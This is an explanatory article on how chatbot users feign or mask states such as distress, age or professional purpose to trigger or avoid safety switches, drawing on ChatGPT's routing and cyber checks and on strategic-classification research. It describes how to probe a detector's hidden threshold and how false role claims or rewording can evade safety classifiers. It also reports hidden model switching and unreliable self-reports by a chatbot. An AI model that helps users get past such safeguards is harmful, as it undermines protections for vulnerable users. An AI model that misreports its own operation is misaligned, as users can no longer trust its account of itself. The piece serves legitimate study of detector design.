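# How users feign or mask dialogue states to trigger or avoid changes in AI behaviour

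## What state detectors are and what they switch

Many AI chat systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, change their behaviour based on what they infer about the user or the conversation. They may infer that the user is in acute distress, intends to do harm, is under 18, has a professional reason to ask, or is writing fiction. Any such condition is a *dialogue state*. The part of the system that infers it from what the user writes and does is a *state detector*, or detector for short. The resulting change is a *behaviour switch*, such as a refusal, a referral to a crisis line, a switch to a different model, or a restricted mode for teenagers.

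Users notice these switches, and some change what they write in response. *Feigning* means presenting a state one is not in, and *masking* means hiding a state one is in, by wording, omission or denial. *Adaptation* is the broader term for any change in what users write or reveal because of how they expect the detector to react. Computer scientists have a theory of such behaviour, called *strategic classification*, in which people can alter the features a classifier uses, with some effort or expense, to get the result they want.

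### From a message to a changed reply

Suppose a user writes that he cannot see the point of going on. The application combines his message with the earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes with facts about the account such as a stated age. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, gives this input a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags the input *x* when its score *s(x)* is at least the *threshold* *t*. The user sees neither the score nor the threshold. With *t* at 0.8, his message triggers a change in the AI's behaviour, and with *t* at 0.9 he gets an ordinary reply.

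Classifiers can also check the model's answer before the user gets it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block responses that violate the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users.

The model that writes a chatbot's replies can also act as the detector, so a chatbot can work without a separate classifier. OpenAI trains its models to respond supportively when someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves, and to refer Americans who express suicidal intent to 988, the national crisis line. No one sets the effective threshold as a number; it results from training and can drift during a chat. OpenAI acknowledged in a post that ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A classifier's threshold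 is easier to adjust. In the same post, OpenAI said that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds in response.

The law now requires some switches. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which they can hardly do without some kind of detector.

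Switches differ in how much they cover. A per-message switch changes one reply. A per-conversation switch lasts for the rest of the chat, as when a model declines an ordinary-looking request because of something the user wrote twenty messages earlier. A per-account switch applies to every new chat, as restrictions for teenagers do. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began in January 2026 to use an account's age, usual hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age to predict whether the user is under 18. Where the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 experience, a default that OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) had set out the previous autumn. Adults who are misclassified can verify their age.

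Account-level switches rest on the assumption that each account has one user. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens promises safer AI*, an article on the teenage version that OpenAI launched in August 2026, cites a survey in which 62% of Indian teenagers used shared devices. The survey did not cover shared ChatGPT accounts, but when people share one, the detector infers a single age from the habits of several users.

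The scope of a switch also affects how users adapt. If it applies to a single message, a user who sets off a false alarm loses one reply and can immediately try again with different words. An account flag stays in place however the user phrases the next message, which gives them more reason to be careful before they are flagged.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a different model. ChatGPT already had a router, a component that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI added a safety trigger to it. The router examines a user's message in the context of the conversation. If it detects signs of acute distress, it passes the message to a reasoning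 model such as GPT-5-thinking, even if the user selected another model, such as GPT-4o, an older one that many people had grown attached to. OpenAI's stated reason was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were more resistant to adversarial prompts.

Testing began that month, and GPT-4o's users objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). He said that routing happened message by message, that the switch from the default model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He also described the trigger more broadly than the announcement had, as covering "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports that users who investigated the router found it also switched models for harmless emotional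 messages.

OpenAI soon changed this arrangement. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, and judged it as good as the reasoning model on these questions. Sensitive messages from people who had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model now went to GPT-5 Instant, which answered sooner. In December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for the free plan and for Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI's note on the change mentions only reasoning, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also removed distress routing for those users, and that OpenAI justified this by citing the better safety scores of the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

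Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching until 14 September 2026. OpenAI then withdrew it for hard questions but still allowed ChatGPT to switch automatically for safety purposes. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this exception in October. By November OpenAI had removed the page's whole passage on automatic switching, including the parts unrelated to safety, so the removal is only weak evidence that ChatGPT no longer switches for safety.

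While the routing shrank, OpenAI expanded the information its detection uses. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier signs of suicide risk or of intent to harm others. A separate model writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can therefore respond more cautiously to a request that would look innocent in a new chat because of what the user said in an earlier one. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses in scenarios spread over several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders cannot work out how many cases the model still missed.

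By late 2026, a paying user in distress may get a different model, while a free user most likely gets the usual one, which is trained to adjust its tone. Other people may also be alerted. Since May 2026, an adult can name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT may notify if automated systems and human reviewers see a serious risk of suicide. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a similar alert.

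### OpenAI's rerouting of suspected cyber misuse

A company testing its own network and an attacker trying to break into it may both ask how to find its weaknesses. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first with High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for grading dangerous capabilities, and added safeguards to match.

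OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex first worked. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. Separate classifiers monitored traffic for suspicious activity, and the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI was adding a notice in its coding tools to tell developers when this happened, and the logs for its API, through which other companies' software calls the models, showed which model had responded. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity. OpenAI expected some false alarms among developers doing legitimate work, and planned to switch in most cases from checking accounts to checking single requests.

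For GPT-5.6, which followed in mid-2026, the company replaced the automatic reroute with a pause. A help page by OpenAI on the additional safety checks describes the sequence:

1. The user sends a request about, for example, a software vulnerability, and the content of the request or of the response triggers an additional automated check.
2. The answer waits while the check runs, and a message informs the user of the delay.
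3. The user can wait, or can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use this check.
4. If the answer passes, it continues. If it fails, the user gets a notice that the content can't be shown.

Users now choose whether to take the weaker model, but OpenAI has kept account-level checks. If an account has recently sent many cyber or biological requests that automated systems class as potentially risky, the check may run on every request it makes to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A developer who analyses malware in the morning may therefore have to wait longer for help with a spreadsheet that afternoon. The flag on the account lapses when recent activity no longer meets the criteria, and new risky activity prolongs it. It is designed to apply across ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, when someone uses both under the same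 account.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes stricter rules for the API as of November 2026. When suspicious activity passes defined thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. If a customer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one person's messages can cut off colleagues who have never discussed the subject. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests. Customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

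### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three ratios describe how often a detector is wrong. The *false-positive rate* is the share of conversations without the state that the detector flags. The *false-negative rate* is the share of conversations with the state that it misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that have the state. A *false alarm* is a single false positive as the user experiences it.

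The states that matter most are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 150 of 100,000 users with one conversation each would be in that state. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 135 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

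| | State present | State absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

The false-negative rate is 15/150, or 10%, and the false-positive rate is 999/99,850, or 1%. But precision is 135/1,134, about 12%, so about seven of every eight people who trigger the switch are not in the state it is meant for. With the same error rates, a detector that judges single messages would have a precision of about 4%, because OpenAI put the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking at only 0.05%.

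Raising the threshold would avoid flagging many of the 999, but it would also miss more than 15 of the people in danger. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, much as a good test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Real false-negative rates are hard to establish, but one outside test suggests they can be far above the table's 10%. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline number in 23% of those cases, compared with 33% for the version teenagers had used before August 2026. These figures measure the switch directly but the detector only indirectly.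 If ChatGPT recognised the danger and sent the teenager to a doctor but left out the number, the reply would count as a miss, and the teen version referred to a specific medical or mental-health professional 58% of the time.

Feigning and masking change these counts. Someone who successfully masks suicidal thoughts moves from the 135 detected to the 15 missed, and someone who feigns them joins the 999 false positives. Both also distort the estimate of how common the state is. OpenAI's 0.15% is based on what people write, so it leaves out those who masked the state and includes those who feigned it convincingly. If enough users adapt, the detector's inputs will differ from those its developers trained and tested it on (a *distribution shift*), and the error rates they measured may no longer hold.

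### Four cases

People feign and mask both with and without harmful aims, which makes four cases. In one, a man who wants to break into his former employer's network feigns by telling a chatbot that he is a security tester with the firm's permission. In another, a woman puzzled by her own blood test feigns harmlessly, claiming to be a medical student because she is tired of replies that tell her to ask her doctor.

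Masking divides in the same way. Someone who means to follow a former partner asks how location sharing works on a phone without mentioning the partner. A student who has had suicidal thoughts asks for help sleeping but does not mention them, because the last time she did, the reply was a hotline number. Her aim is harmless, but a correct detection might have helped her, and she may be the only person the masking harms.

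The cases can overlap. A fifteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth masks his age by feigning adulthood, and a detector cannot observe a user's aims directly. Some adaptation also falls outside all four cases. OpenAI advises people whose permitted request was blocked to try again with a narrower scope and to leave out exploit details that a defensive purpose does not need. A security engineer who follows that advice has no harmful intent to hide, but she still changes what she writes because of how she expects the detector to respond, as other developers do after a false alarm.

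## How users find out what a detector responds to

Users who want to trigger or avoid a change in an AI's behaviour first have to work out what causes it. AI companies publish little about what their detectors respond to and almost nothing about thresholds. Users therefore rely on notices in the interface, changes in the chatbot's tone, company policies, their own experiments and advice from other users.

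### Notices, tone and published policies

A notice in the interface is the clearest evidence of what a detector responds to. When ChatGPT sent a sensitive message to a different model in autumn 2025, it could add the note "Used GPT-5" under the reply. The user then knew that this message had triggered the switch, but not which part of it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one participant reported that desktop users had to hover over a small icon to see the note, and that the mobile app gave no sign of the switch. Another forum post, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, objected that the interface still displayed GPT-4o while GPT-5 answered.

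Asking the chatbot which model is active is less reliable. OpenAI's Nick Turley had told users that it would name the active model. But a participant in Diana's thread quoted a help page where OpenAI warned that the chatbot's description of its own model is generated text that can be wrong, and told users to trust the note instead. Users who relied on the chatbot's answer could have recorded switches that never happened.

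When there was no note, users judged by the tone of the replies. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes the replies after a switch as more filtered and less spontaneous. Stock phrases and sudden refusals are similar clues, but all of these can also appear when a company changes a model's style for everyone, without any detector. Diana rated GPT-4o's fiction on seven qualities before and after about 9 October, and the total fell from 14 out of 14 to 4. She scored the texts herself, knowing which was which. Tone alone also could not settle why the replies had changed. One user who responded to Diana argued that OpenAI was protecting vulnerable people, and another that it was saving money by using a cheaper model.

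Policies usually name the topic a detector responds to but not the threshold. In its announcement of 2 September 2025, OpenAI gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what would trigger routing. Many readers took this example as the threshold and compared it with what they saw later that month.

### The investigations of September 2025

On 27 September a user posted a thread on X showing that a model other than the selected one was answering some messages. The evidence was telemetry, technical records of how the system had handled each message. According to The Decoder, others who checked got similar results.

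The next day, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. For the rerouted messages, the telemetry showed that an automatic switcher was on and had taken effect, and that a model called gpt-5-chat-safety had written the reply. OpenAI had never mentioned a model of that name.

Lex then sorted the rerouted messages by intent, using a copy of the language model DeepSeek V3.1. Some contained no distress. One expressed pleasure at something the chatbot had written. Another asked how the views of "Nexus", a persona Lex had given the chatbot, differed from those of the underlying model. Lex also compared two requests to condense the previous reply. GPT-5 answered the plain one, while the safety model answered the one that opened with praise and addressed the chatbot as Nexus.

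Lex concluded that any emotional or persona-related wording triggered the router, and that OpenAI was policing users' attachment to the chatbot. The telemetry is good evidence that switches happened, and that they happened without distress, but much weaker evidence for the rule Lex inferred. Lex classified the messages that had triggered the switch, so it is unclear how many equally warm messages did not trigger it. The paired requests differed in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in a conversation. To separate the effects of the praise and the name, Lex would have needed to send four versions of the request (with both, with only one or the other, and with neither), each in an identical chat.

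Users also suspected a second hidden route. The Decoder reported that a model called gpt-5-a-t-mini seemed to take over when a request might be illegal.

Turley confirmed the routing within about a day of the first thread. He described a broad trigger close to what users had found, but did not address the persona trigger or the suspected second route, or list the topics covered. TechRadar's David Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, noted that subscribers could not turn the routing off and that it was still unclear when it would apply. Lex's word "undisclosed" is only partly fair, since OpenAI had described the plan 25 days before users discovered the routing, but had not disclosed the start date, the model or the breadth of the trigger.

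### Searching for a threshold

Lex's test was a small version of a search that can, in ideal conditions, be very fast. Suppose that a detector's hidden threshold, somewhere between 0 and 1, never changes, and that the user can see each verdict and can write a message with any score she likes. She starts at 0.5. If the detector doesn't flag the message, the threshold must be higher, so she tries 0.75, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. With a threshold of 0.8, the search runs like this:

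| Trial | Score tried | Flagged? | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | No | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Yes | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | Yes | 0.75 and 0.8125 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.7998 | No | 0.7998 and 0.8008 |

After *n* trials the range is 1/2ⁿ wide. Ten trials narrow it to 1/1024, or about 0.001.

Real detectors violate nearly all of these assumptions. The simplest problem is noise. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the chance that all ten verdicts in a search are right is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and a single wrong verdict permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Running each trial five times and taking the majority verdict raises that chance to about 92%, but takes fifty runs instead of ten.

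Users control their words but not the score, and have to guess which of two messages the detector would score higher. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations. Testing features one at a time would be enough only if each simply added to the score, and one feature may matter only when another is present. For example, a question about a former partner's address may look suspicious only after an angry message. Earlier turns also affect the score, and since OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026, earlier chats may affect it even in a new chat.

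The detector may also change while users are testing it, so what they have learned about its limits may no longer apply. On 3 October 2025, six days after users exposed the routing, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to model releases, paraphrases a user who complained that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had been having safely for months.

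Account-level penalties limit how many times a user can set off the detector. The search in the table does so four times. If the company suspended accounts at the third flag, the search would end on the seventh trial, leaving a range eight times as wide as the full search would. A user who could risk only one flag would have to start at the bottom and move up one step at a time, which could take 1,023 trials to match the full search's precision. Penalties can also make the results harder to interpret. Once OpenAI's extra cyber check runs on every request from an account, a pause no longer shows that the latest request looked risky. These obstacles affect honest users who want to keep their only account more than they affect people willing to discard accounts.

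### Copied advice and mistaken theories

Few people need to test what a detector responds to if somebody else has published the answer. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model was set up. Wu did not measure whether readers changed their own prompts, but the numbers show how large an audience one user's finding could reach.

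Models of strategic classification usually assume that each person responds to the classifier independently. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead model people who imitate someone similar who has already got the decision they want, as a job applicant might copy the CV of a friend who was hired. In this model, what people can do depends on whose success they can see. Lv and colleagues simulated this behaviour and did not observe it in chatbot users, though it fits the way advice spreads on forums. If chatbot users do copy each other this way, many would adopt the same wording at about the same time.

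The advice may be wrong. Researchers call ordinary users' explanations of a hidden algorithm *folk theories*. Wu cites a 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues, who found that Facebook users reasoned about the hidden ranking of their News Feed from the results they saw. ChatGPT users did the same. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one user believed that long chats became stuck on a restricted model once they exceeded the system's memory. OpenAI's support staff replied that a safety test was moving certain messages, but the user still suspected a bug.

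Users can keep believing a mistaken theory because the remedy it suggests works. Someone who blames the length of the chat will start a new one. That may well stop the switching, but by removing the earlier emotional messages from the context rather than by making the chat shorter. The user then has good reason to recommend starting a new chat, but will give the wrong explanation for why it works.

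### Altered spellings on social media

People adapted to hidden moderation rules long before chatbots had them. In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises a 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, who searched about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for altered spellings of 17 moderated tags. They found an average of about 40 variants per tag, and the variants grew more complex over time. Posts with the altered tags drew 15–30% more participation and support than those with the originals, and more often concerned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide.

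Chancellor and colleagues had no comparison group without a ban, so their study can't establish the further claim in Georgia Tech's headline that banning words "makes it worse". The most committed members may have been the ones who learned the new spellings, in which case the ban gathered them in one place without making anyone more ill. The evidence that users adapted is much stronger.

A follow-up study, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that altered spellings in over two million Instagram posts became more frequent and moved further from the original words. Newcomers adopted the most extreme forms. They had not been there to test the filter at each step, so they probably learned the spellings by copying other members.

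People on TikTok and elsewhere call such disguised language *algospeak*. Much of it disguises harmless content. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who disguise words such as "lesbian" because they fear that the moderation system will suppress their videos. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) reports the same tactic among creators who believe the platform is quietly limiting their reach, which can also reduce their income. Neither group can see the moderation rules, so some users may be disguising words that no filter targets.

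In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) asked seven language models to classify and decode 700 disguised versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19. Heavier disguise generally made the statements harder to detect, but also harder to understand. A single unfamiliar code word cut one model's rate of correct decoding to 40%. Human readers who know the slang would probably do better.

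This trade-off is more severe in a chatbot than on TikTok, where messages are meant for people and the detector only screens them. A chatbot has to understand a message to answer it, so a disguise that misleads the model itself is likely to spoil the answer too. Changing the tone or leaving out context loses less of the meaning, and the ChatGPT users who wrote about routing focused mostly on tone and context rather than spelling.

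### Whether secrecy helps

Lex demanded that OpenAI publish the kinds of message that trigger its router. The usual argument against publication is that people could then game a detector without first working out what triggers it. The counterargument goes back to the 2016 paper in which Hardt and colleagues named strategic classification. They warned that information about a classifier leaks, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions.

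*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mathematically compares keeping a classifier's rule secret with making it public. It defines the *price of opacity* as the classifier's error rate when users respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the classifier less accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50. It knows that applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, so it sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, everyone from 50 upwards can reach it and no one below 50 can, so the bank makes no mistakes. But suppose it keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is 57. Those between 50 and 57 raise their scores only to 57, and those between 57 and 60 do nothing because they think they are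 already safe. The bank then rejects every qualified applicant between 50 and 60, even though they misjudged the bar by only 3 points. If applicants had guessed 63 instead, only those between 50 and 53 would have lost out, because they would have thought they couldn't reach the bar.

The general result concerns the people whom the classifier treats differently depending on whether they know the rule. Secrecy is certain to increase errors if

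P(*E*) > 2·err(*f*\*) + 2ε,

where P(*E*) is the share of such people, err(*f*\*) is the error rate of the best possible classifier under a published rule, and ε is how far the company's own classifier falls short of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price, in which users' mistakes happened to cancel out the classifier's.

The study tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would change their details. Keeping the lending rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under a secret one if they had little information. One simulated applicant would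 have got the loan with her true details, but she changed them because the bank had turned down almost everyone she knew, and it rejected her. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a company that keeps updating its classifier. Users can't see the current version, so they respond to an average of past ones, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. Keeping the classifier secret can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by *k*, the largest number of different starting points that users can disguise as the same one. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 10. Users with long memories cause the most mistakes, because they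 keep adapting to rules the company has dropped.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Shao and colleagues consider the worst possible sequence of users, a classifier that makes no random choices, and a problem that some classifier could solve without error. Ghalme and colleagues assume that the company designs its classifier as if users knew the rule; if it could predict their mistaken estimates, it could allow for them. Both models also limit how far people can change the classifier's input. The bank's bar works because nobody can add more than 10 points. In a chat, a user can falsely claim to be a security tester in one sentence, so publishing a rule that accepted such claims would help liars as much as professionals.

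Much of the dispute over secrecy is about which errors matter more. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy never admits anyone the published rule would have kept out. It only turns away more people, some qualified and some not. The price of opacity counts wrongful admissions and wrongful rejections equally. A company trying to keep its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks may accept wrongly refusing many engineers to stop one more attacker, so secrecy can be worthwhile for it even when the price of opacity is high. The case for secrecy is weaker for a router that reacts to affection, because a miss does little harm and most of the people it catches are honest. Companies can also publish part of the rule. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work on releasing a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be a list of the topics that trigger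 a switch, without the thresholds.

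## When feigning or masking pays

A user who has worked out what triggers a behaviour switch must still decide whether to act on that knowledge. Rewording a message takes effort and can make the answer worse, and the switch may be only a small nuisance. In strategic classification, the user decides by comparing the drawbacks of rewording with those of the switch.

### The best-response model

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, worked this idea out for spam. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other reacts. Here, an email provider commits to a filter, and senders then redesign their messages in response. A spammer wants to get past the filter only to make money, so he changes a message no more than is profitable. Each change has drawbacks for him, partly because it distorts what the message was meant to convey.

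Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this into a general model of people facing a decision rule. The system publishes a rule *f*. A person whose true features are *x* looks at the rule and presents the features *x′* that maximise

*f(x′)* − *c(x, x′)*.

Here *x* is what the system would have observed if the person had ignored the rule, and *x′* is what it observes instead. The benefit, *f(x′)*, is 1 if the rule gives the person the outcome they want and 0 otherwise. The cost of presenting *x′* when the truth is *x* is *c(x, x′)*, measured in the same units, so a cost of 0.5 is half of what the good outcome is worth. In the solution, called the *best response*, someone who already gets the good outcome changes nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost *x′* that would get it, and presents that if the cost is less than 1. Hardt and colleagues score the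 outcomes as 1 and −1, which raises this limit to 2, but later work mostly uses 1 and 0.

Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, because that number predicts good grades. Parents can buy an attic full of unread books, which changes *x′* without changing the child.

In a chat, the features are everything the detector receives, including the wording, tone, stated purpose, earlier messages and facts about the account. The good outcome is usually an ordinary reply. Users mask by removing something from *x′* and feign by adding something to it.

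The effort of typing is the smallest drawback of feigning or masking. Users may also feel uneasy about lying or fear for their account, and the new wording may get them a worse answer. Hardt and colleagues describe a spammer whose message links to malware. Removing the link gets the message past the filter but defeats its purpose. Users with harmless aims run into the same problem. A woman who falsely says she is a medical student may get an explanation of her blood test that she can't follow, and a patient who leaves out his other medicines to keep a question simple gets an answer that doesn't account for them.

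The model does not cover changes that alter the request itself. For example, an engineer who removes exploit details she doesn't need is asking for something less risky, so a detector that then allows the request is correct.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the state a user presents matters. Researchers edited a language model's internal representation of whether its user was benign or adversarial and left the request unchanged. The refusal rate changed with the edit but levelled off before reaching zero. The model therefore refuses some requests whoever seems to be asking, and feigning a good purpose wouldn't help with those. Because the researchers edited the model's internals directly, the experiment doesn't show how much users could change the refusal rate through what they write.

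### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a detector gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses any message that scores above 0.6. Every user gains 1 from avoiding a refusal and loses 5x from lowering their score by x.

Nobody will then move further than 1/5, or 0.2. A user at 0.7 has to come down by 0.1. She loses 0.5 by rewriting and gains 1, so she ends up 0.5 better off than if she had accepted the refusal. A user at 0.85 would lose 1.25 to gain 1, so he sends his message unchanged. Everyone between 0.6 and 0.8 rewrites, and the detector refuses only those who started above 0.8. In *The Strategic Perceptron*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020) point out that a tiny difference in starting position separates people who make the largest change from people who make none.

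The company wanted to stop everyone above 0.6, so it lowers the threshold to 0.4.

| True score | Threshold at 0.6 | Threshold at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Writes freely | Writes freely |
| 0.5 | Writes freely | Rewrites at a cost of 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Rewrites at a cost of 0.5 | Accepts refusal (rewriting would cost 1.5) |
| 0.9 | Accepts refusal (rewriting would cost 1.5) | Accepts refusal (rewriting would cost 2.5) |

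The detector now refuses exactly the people the company meant it to refuse. But harmless users who score between 0.4 and 0.6, and who used to write as they liked, have to rewrite their messages or accept a refusal. The detector's accuracy doesn't reflect this burden as long as all of these users know they need to rewrite and do so.

Lowering the threshold works only because rewriting takes a lot of effort. If the effort were 1 per unit, anyone would find it worthwhile to move the whole length of the scale. To stop people above 0.6, the company would need a threshold of −0.4, which isn't on the scale. A chatbot is close to this situation if one sentence about the user's job greatly lowers its estimate of the risk.

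### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave the harmless users' expense a name. The *social burden* of a rule is the average cost that people who deserve the good outcome must pay to get it:

*B(f)* = E[ min *c(x, x′)* over all *x′* with *f(x′)* = 1 | *y* = 1 ],

where *y* = 1 marks the deserving. Milli and colleagues write about lending, where a stricter rule means a higher credit score. For a risk detector, the deserving are the harmless users, the good outcome is not being flagged, and a stricter rule means a lower threshold.

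They proved that when people adapt, any threshold more accurate than the one that would be best if nobody adapted also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate threshold imposes the highest burden worth considering, since increasing the burden further would not improve accuracy.

The trade need not be even, though. If the example also includes 600 harmless users, spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.4 makes the 200 users above it lose 0.5 each on average, or the value of 100 ordinary replies in total. A threshold of 0.5 affects only 100 users, who lose 0.25 each on average, for a total of 25. The milder change still stops people between 0.7 and 0.8, half of the range that had been slipping through, at a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing between the two extremes in this way, according to what is at stake.

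Their theorem compares rules that use the same information, so a company that gives its detector better evidence may be able to make fewer mistakes without asking more of harmless users.

The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues show that deserving members of a disadvantaged group may start further than others from the bar for acceptance, or may find it harder to reach. They illustrate the worse starting position with grammatical errors in job applications, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but have another explanation in someone writing a second language. A risk detector could similarly misread blunt or clumsy English from second-language writers, who would probably also need longer to find a softer phrase. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Milli and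 colleagues used these scores, with assumptions about how hard they are to improve, to simulate a lender raising its bar, and the difference in burden between the groups grew.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) showed that even the best single threshold makes mistakes when some users need more effort than others to change their scores. Suppose some users in the example need 10 units of effort per unit of score instead of 5, perhaps because they write less fluently, and can therefore move only 0.1. The company sets the threshold at 0.45. Fluent users now get through from starting scores as high as 0.65, including some users the company wanted to stop. Less fluent users get through only from 0.55 or below, so the detector refuses harmless people between 0.55 and 0.6. A lower threshold would stop more of the fluent evaders but also refuse more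 of the harmless, less fluent users.

Making it easier for the second group to adapt, for instance with a guide to phrasing requests, is not always a remedy. Hu and colleagues found cases in which such help leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the institution, which sets a new rule once it knows that more people can adapt.

Equalising the results does not necessarily help either. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) showed that a classifier can accept equal shares of two groups and still be harder for one of them to adapt to. Keswani and Celis mention Black activists who reword posts to get past moderation tools, much like the TikTok users who disguise harmless words. Two groups of chatbot users could likewise face the same refusal rate even though one has to reword far more messages. Keswani and Celis regard such rewording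 as recourse, a way for people to correct a wrong decision themselves, and want it to be equally available to everyone. "Recourse" is a more accurate term than "gaming" for what many honest users are doing.

### Why a bare statement is weak evidence

The easiest way to change a message is often to add a claim, such as "I'm a nurse" or "I have permission to test this network". Economists studied when to believe such claims long before chatbots existed.

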